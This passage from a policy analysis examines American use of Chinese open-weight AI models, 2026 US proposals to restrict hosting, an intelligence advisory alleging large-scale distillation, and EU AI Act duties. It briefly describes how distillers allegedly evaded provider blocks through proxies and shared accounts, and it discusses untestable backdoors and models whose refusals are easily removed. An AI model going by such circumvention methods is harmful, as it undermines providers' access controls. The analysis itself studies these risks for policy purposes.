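A share of tokens is also very different from a share of spending. Fortune gives prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable. If all the Chinese models had charged GLM-5.2's price and all the others Fable's, the Chinese models' 57% share of tokens would have been about 10% of spending. Customers used many models at different prices, so the true share was probably different. Still, looking only at spending could easily miss most of the use, while looking only at tokens could overestimate how much valuable work the Chinese models did. DoorDash, for example,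 gives its harder tasks to an American model.

The estimate about startups is much less striking if it covers only those that use open-weight models than if it covers all startups.

The most informative numbers are those the committees obtained from the companies themselves. Airbnb's daily volumes and DoorDash's 25 families describe real deployments, but they cannot be scaled up to the whole economy because the committees did not choose the companies at random. Asking a random sample of companies which models they run, for what tasks and at what volume would be much better, provided the companies knew the answers, which many of Cursor's customers would not have known in March.

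### The comparison with Huawei

The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that this equipment endangered American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to provide $5 billion to remove and replace it. The chairmen fear that Chinese AI will spread in the same way and that removing it will be just as slow and expensive.

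The first half of the comparison fits well, because Chesky, Fang and Anysphere all chose Chinese models for the reasons that attracted the rural carriers. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said his company had halved its AI spending by moving more of its employees' work to Kimi and GLM models. American open-weight alternatives were weaker, and the best of them came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models.

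The second half fits less well. To remove a Huawei radio, a carrier has to send someone up a tower, and until then it may need Huawei's parts and updates. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or stops dealing with Americans. Anyone can test the weights, although no test can rule out a hidden backdoor. Changing models usually means changing software. The chairmen's foreword warns that replacing embedded models "can take months of work", but DoorDash estimated up to six months for only one model and expected to replace most of the others almost at once.

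Anysphere had the most to lose, because its own training on top of Kimi took three-quarters of the computing behind Composer 2. With a new base it would have to repeat that training, although it could reuse its data and simulated coding sessions. It has already started to move away from Kimi. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere on 14 August 2026, according to tbreak. Cursor presents Grok 4.6, released the same week, as an early result of their work together. Few companies can leave a Chinese base model by joining an owner with that much computing power. Smaller ones can turn to American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Perplexity and several coding companies were already adopting it in March, according to VentureBeat.

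Dependence on future models is more serious. A company can keep Kimi K2.5 forever, but it will want something better within a year. The chairmen note that newer licences require some large users to negotiate with the developer, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. If either made new Chinese models unavailable, the company would have to keep an ageing model, accept a weaker American one or pay for a closed one. That could be expensive, but its products would keep working in the meantime. The cost of returning to closed American models is also a rough measure of the company's dependence. Coinbase would have to roughly double its spending on AI.

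As the chairmen argue, AI is in one respect a harder case than Huawei. A radio has its maker's name on it and stays where it is installed, but a model can pass through several companies, each of which can change and rename it. DoorDash could count its 25 model families because it had approved them itself. If it had bought a finished product such as Composer 2, it might not have known to count the underlying model.

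The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other Chinese models, and noted that major American companies use some of the same model families. This overlap is weak evidence that those companies are in danger, because any army can download an open-weight model, just as Airbnb can, and using one copy does not affect the others.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, predicts that companies and utilities will ignore security to save money (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The three cases support him only in part. Airbnb kept its customers' data on American servers, while Anysphere chose its base model with tests that did not cover security. But all three are technology companies with engineers who can compare models and replace them. A small water utility that buys its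 software from a contractor may not know which model it contains, and may have nobody who could replace it. Its position would be much closer to that of the rural carriers.

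## United States proposals of 2026 to restrict or govern hosting

As of late November 2026, no federal rule barred a private American company from downloading a Chinese open-weight model, running it and selling access to it, although officials had threatened sanctions and Congress was considering bills on government use. The rules in force mostly concerned what governments bought and ran themselves.

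### What is law and what is only proposed

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to comply, or would have to |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems | Law since December 2025 | The Pentagon |
| Executive order on host liability | Considered and dropped in 2025, not issued since | American companies that host Chinese models |
| Entity List designation of Moonshot | Threatened in July 2026, not made | Anyone exporting to Moonshot |
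| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced in the House on 1 October | Federal agencies and their software suppliers |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Approved in committee | The Pentagon and its suppliers |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion in November | American companies that use them |

Sharma (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. State bans are similar. For example, Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, but private companies there can still use it.

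The plan to make hosts liable predates the news reports of summer 2026. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the White House considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. The Commerce Department also circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at the models. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped both efforts. Some of them have since left, and the release of Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban in July 2026. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no broad commercial ban by mid-October.

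Moonshot's designation has also remained a threat. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms by June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and listings were "on the table". Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought some companies seemed certain to be listed. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba in November because of the risk that advanced chips would be diverted. The department did not list Alibaba itself, and the decision does not restrict Qwen. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from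 indirect access*, describes a rule issued the same month on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. That rule doesn't affect an American host either.

The newest idea is to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters in November that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed it. *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the Reuters story as carried by The Jerusalem Post, describes disclosure as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

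Both bills in the table would cover more than the Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern" and from buying software that relies on those models. Zhou describes section 1651 as covering models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai), and models substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. That description would almost certainly include Composer 2, because Cursor built it on Kimi.

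Neither bill was law in early December. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a defence bill passed by the full House with one that had passed only the Senate committee. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still an unnumbered bill on 8 December. A host that sells to the Pentagon needs to check whether section 1651 is in the final act.

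### What the Entity List means for someone who downloads weights

The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the terms for the firms added in November. Exporters need a licence "for all items subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technical information. Officials will review applications with a "presumption of denial".

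The Entity List restricts exports to listed companies, whereas downloading weights transfers files from the company to the user. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. Hugging Face has publicly described running GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Axios's description of a listing as "effectively cutting off U.S. access without a license" is therefore too strong for published weights.

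A host could still break the rules by sending something back to the developer. For example, an American company that improves GLM-5.2 might need a licence to email the modified weights to Z.ai, or to send it unpublished source code to get help with a fault. Listing Moonshot would also complicate the agreement that large cloud companies need with it before they can sell access to Kimi K3. The listing would not itself forbid them to sign or pay, but they might need a licence to give Moonshot software or technical data, and many large companies avoid listed firms altogether.

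Treasury sanctions would be more serious because they can prohibit Americans from having any dealings with a company. A cloud company could then be unable to enter the K3 agreement or keep paying under it.

A listing is therefore mainly a way to hinder a developer's next model by making American chips and software harder to obtain. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues more generally that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls have to apply at other points.

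### The accusation of large-scale distillation

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying abilities from American models through distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models.

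They also describe how the companies allegedly did it. American developers block users in China, so the companies sent requests through proxies known as "transfer stations", which hid their origin. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among staff. If a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another.

For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models involved and the abilities copied, such as legal work and software engineering. The entries for these two companies contain no account records, sample exchanges, or counts of the tokens taken from each model, so an outsider can't check the accusation.

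Some entries in the lists are also odd. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, so Moonshot would not have needed a proxy to use it. These oddities are a reason to want the underlying records, though they don't refute the accusation.

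According to Lawfare, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, which fits the agencies' "billions" but is a tiny share of the many trillions that a large model typically learns from in its first stage of training. Later stages use much less data, so good examples can have a large effect there. The totals alone therefore can't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

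Even some Americans in the industry doubt that distillation explains the results. Uren reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, did not think it could explain Kimi K3's performance. His opinion carries some weight because OpenAI is one of the alleged victims. The researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks the effect of distillation is overstated.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Defense One's report on the September advisory, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, includes no reply from the six companies.

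One of the agencies' recommendations is that American developers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers, to make the copied data less useful. This could affect ordinary customers, because developers will sometimes suspect the wrong people. PBS quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution comparing the task of separating distillation from legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Anthropic introduced its own detection system in October and reported a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to Zhou. If that is the share of legitimate customers flagged, the system could still flag up to 1,000 in every million. Anthropic's published measures are usage limits, bans and charges, but a developer that followed the agencies' advice might give some legitimate customers worse answers without telling them.

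The advisory creates no legal duty for someone who hosts one of the resulting models. The agencies address their recommendations to American AI developers, and they allege breaches of contract by whoever used the accounts. A company that only downloaded Qwen did not agree to the terms of those accounts.

A trade-secret claim is easier to imagine. Under American law, a person can be liable for using a secret if they have reason to know that someone else obtained it improperly, and a host would now find it hard to deny knowing about the accusation. But an American developer would have to show that the answers it sells to customers contain a secret, and that the host uses that secret when it runs Qwen. The risk seems small for most companies, but it is probably greater for a big cloud platform, which earns money from the model and is worth suing.

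### A ban, tested on one hospital

Suppose a private American hospital runs a Qwen model on its own servers. The model summarises patients' records before discharge, and a doctor checks every summary. The model has no internet access, and no patient data reaches Alibaba. The hospital treats patients whose bills the government pays, but it sells nothing to federal agencies.

The best argument for a ban is that it would be cheaper now than later. Congress first set aside only $1.9 billion of the $5 billion needed to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, and Sharma reports that the work was still unfinished six years later. A ban could also have a large effect even if regulators didn't find every download, because a few well-known companies provide much of the hosting.

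The Commerce Department may already have the power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending prompts to Chinese APIs. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes a department programme for foreign information and communications technology and services (ICTS) that could impose such a ban. In 2024 the department used the programme to ban the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel the company to help Russian intelligence. In 2025 it banned a category of technology for connected cars from any supplier subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

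The Kaspersky case is a better precedent for banning a developer's API than for banning downloaded weights. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and normally receives updates from its maker. The hospital's copy of Qwen gets updates from Alibaba only if the hospital installs them. Sharma adds that a true ban on downloads might not be lawful.

A hosting ban would do little against criminals, who are unlikely to obey it. In autumn 2026, an attacker breached several South Korean banks with an AI tool that used a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. Defenders would be more likely to comply, and would lose the kind of help that Hugging Face got from GLM-5.2.

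On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations published a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Just Security notes that the letter doesn't mention China. The omission may have made it easier to sign, but it leaves open the hardest question, whether Chinese models need different rules from American ones. The signatories also have their own interests, since Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that hosts use. A source told Axios that leading closed laboratories or their allies propose a ban on open-source models to the administration every three to five months.

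Tech Policy Press agrees with the campaign that a ban would be a "terrible idea", but argues that open models should still be subject to duties to reduce risk. This position is better than either a ban or an exemption because it allows rules that depend on what a model can do.

A ban would remove the small risk that a backdoor affects the hospital's summaries, but the hospital would have to replace a model that sends no data to China. If it switched to a closed American service, patients' records would leave the building for the first time. The ban would also be hard to enforce, since nobody outside the hospital can see what is running on its servers.

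### Exclusion from federal work and critical infrastructure

A narrower rule would keep Chinese models out of government systems and perhaps out of critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Booz Allen recommended both restrictions after its experiments on Chinese models' code. The House committees' comparison with Huawei also supports such a rule. Their chairmen also cite the Chinese drones that operators of power grids and water systems bought before Washington restricted new drone models.

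The case for excluding the models from federal work is strong because a government may choose its own suppliers, its systems are obvious targets for foreign intelligence, and private companies could still use the models. Agencies would also need to know which models their software contains, so suppliers would have to keep better records.

It is difficult to decide where federal work ends. As Just Security points out, code written for a startup today may end up with a defence contractor tomorrow. A software company with one federal customer may drop Chinese models from all its products, because maintaining two versions is expensive. Zhou expects this kind of chilling effect. The rule on derived models also requires someone to decide when a model trained partly on Qwen's answers becomes "substantially" derived. Without a numerical limit or a test, cautious suppliers will avoid even slight use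 of Chinese models or their outputs.

Neither bill would apply to the private hospital, but the FIREWALL Act would apply to a veterans' hospital because a federal agency runs it. A rule on critical infrastructure would probably cover both hospitals, since the US government counts health care as critical infrastructure. Such a rule would treat a program that drafts summaries for a doctor like one that controls a power station. A rule based on the model's permissions would make more sense. It could bar an untested model from changing prescriptions or operating equipment, but allow it to write drafts that a person checks.

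### Liability for hosts

Liability could give hosts a reason to be careful without requiring the government to inspect them. The host chooses the model, sets its permissions and supplies its filters. The developer may be out of reach in Beijing, and its licence offers no warranty. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls that fail to achieve their aims and says policymakers should recognise the role of the firms that provide access to models.

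The order considered in 2025 would have required hosts to guarantee security, which nobody can do for any model, Chinese or American, because no test can rule out a backdoor. Taken literally, the requirement would have effectively stopped legally cautious companies from hosting the models it covered. A duty to take reasonable precautions would be more workable. It could require the host to test the model, restrict its tools, keep logs and install security fixes. The rule would also need to distinguish breaches the model caused from those it did not. For example, the model's origin shouldn't matter if an intruder used an employee's stolen password.

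Such a rule would change little for the hospital, which hosts the model itself and already has to protect its patients' data. It would matter more if the hospital rented Qwen from a cloud company, because the contract may leave the hospital with most of the risk. Microsoft states in documentation quoted by Just Security that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it makes the customer responsible for evaluating risk and safety. Liability would shift some of that work to the cloud company, which has more experts and could spread the cost over many customers, although the company might respond by offering fewer models.

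### Testing standards and provenance

Just Security proposes testing Chinese models quickly, publishing the results and developing standards that apply equally to American and foreign models. NIST can issue such standards but can't make them binding. Contracts can later require them, as defence contracts now do with SP 800-171, NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information. The test results could also justify an ICTS rule against particular models or uses.

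Slow release of test results is a problem. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in the article that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the government for months. The article estimates that a robust testing operation would cost $60 million a year. Central testing is a better use of that money than dividing it among America's roughly 6,000 hospitals, because each would get only about $10,000, which would not pay for much testing.

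The proposal overstates what tests can prove. Just Security lists the presence of backdoors as "measurable" and would treat a model that passed the standards as safe, but no scan can show that a model has no backdoor. The article also claims that no Chinese model would come close to passing. That is hard to know before anyone has set the pass mark, and the models differ widely. GLM-5.2, for example, resisted every public hijacking attack in CAISI's test.

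A government test result would help the hospital choose a model, but it would apply only to the version tested. The hospital might fine-tune Qwen on its own records or quantise it to save memory, and both can change the model's behaviour. The hospital would still need to check whether the summaries omit allergies or invent diagnoses, which CAISI's published tests don't measure.

The hospital knows that it runs Qwen because it downloaded the files, but it may not know what is inside its billing or appointment software. Provenance rules, such as the AI bill of materials that the House committees propose, would help it find out. The committees group their recommendations under five headings, including "Know What Is Running". Others cover American alternatives, illicit extraction and work with allies. The longest part, at about five pages, covers sharing threat information and strengthening defences.

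Patients would learn less from a public notice like the one in the White House's disclosure idea, because most would not know what the word "Qwen" on a website meant. According to Just Security, such labels are meaningless unless the public can also see good evaluations.

### American open-weight models

The option with the fewest opponents is to give companies a good American model to download. The committees list it first in their recommendations, and they found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that competes on price and performance. Another Just Security article argues that most governments, universities and startups will build on open models because they can't afford to train their own or to depend entirely on closed ones, and that they will use Chinese models if no American one suits them.

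Companies have started to respond. Zhou reports that Reflection AI, a startup in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. Beam has 501 billion weights and is meant for coding and agents. The hospital would need more than twice as much memory for Beam as for the largest general-purpose Qwen3 model, and it might not need a coding model. Qwen is especially useful to such a user because it comes in many sizes. To replace it, American developers would have to publish small, cheap models for ordinary tasks as well as large ones for agents.

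Open American models would reduce dependence on China, but criminals could remove an American model's refusals as easily as a Chinese model's, and public money spent on open models would help attackers as well as hospitals. Developers also need a reason to keep publishing them. Nvidia profits when more people run models on its chips, but a company that sells access to a closed model may lose customers if it gives a similar one away.

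The hospital also has good reasons to prefer open weights to a closed American service. One is that its copy of Qwen would keep working if an American company switched off its own models. In June 2026, Khawam writes, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

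### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act treats a model and the product built on it separately, and a company's duties depend on its role. The European airline from the earlier examples is responsible for its chatbot as a product and must make sure passengers know they are talking to a machine. Running Qwen unchanged inside the chatbot doesn't normally make the airline responsible for the model as well.

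The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of genuinely open models are exempt from most of the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. Kimi K3 may not qualify for the exemption, because its licence requires some large businesses to obtain a separate agreement.

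The exemption also does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb is

training calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would cross the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens, a plausible amount for a model of its size. Providers of models above the threshold must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against attack.

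The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating a company that modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Suppose Qwen was trained on 30 trillion tokens and the airline trains it on another 100 million. By the formula, the airline adds about 0.0003% of the original computing, far below the threshold. Cursor used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as had gone into its Kimi base, so it would be well above the threshold. Cursor's duties as a provider would then cover its own changes, not Moonshot's earlier work.

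Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution and use, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe can count as the model's provider. The company would then have to document training it knows almost nothing about. A European business should check the licence for geographical limits before downloading a model.

An American hospital that uses Qwen only for patients in the United States would normally have none of these duties. A European hospital, like the airline, would be responsible mainly for its own system. Once the relevant part of the Act applies, it would face stricter rules if it let the model make sensitive decisions, such as which emergency patients to treat first.

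### If Beijing limits the releases

China may restrict these models before the United States does. In July, Uren described emerging reports that the Chinese government was considering export controls on new open-weight models. In September, Sharma wrote that it was reportedly considering controls on the weights of the most advanced models.

China has reasons both to keep releasing open models and to stop. Free models win users abroad, and the State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". Zixuan Li, who directs product work at Z.ai, said in November 2025 that openness was necessary "right now" for people to use the company's models. That reason weakens as the models become well known. Uren also doubts that Beijing will remain comfortable with anyone being able to download powerful hacking tools whose safeguards are easy to remove.

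So far, the releases have continued. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about a month after the July reports, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

A limit could not take away the hospital's copy of Qwen, and summarising records doesn't require the newest model. The hospital might run the same version for years if it kept the serving software secure. A company that relies on Chinese models for coding or security work would be affected sooner, because its competitors would move to better ones. Both would be better prepared if their backup model came from another country.
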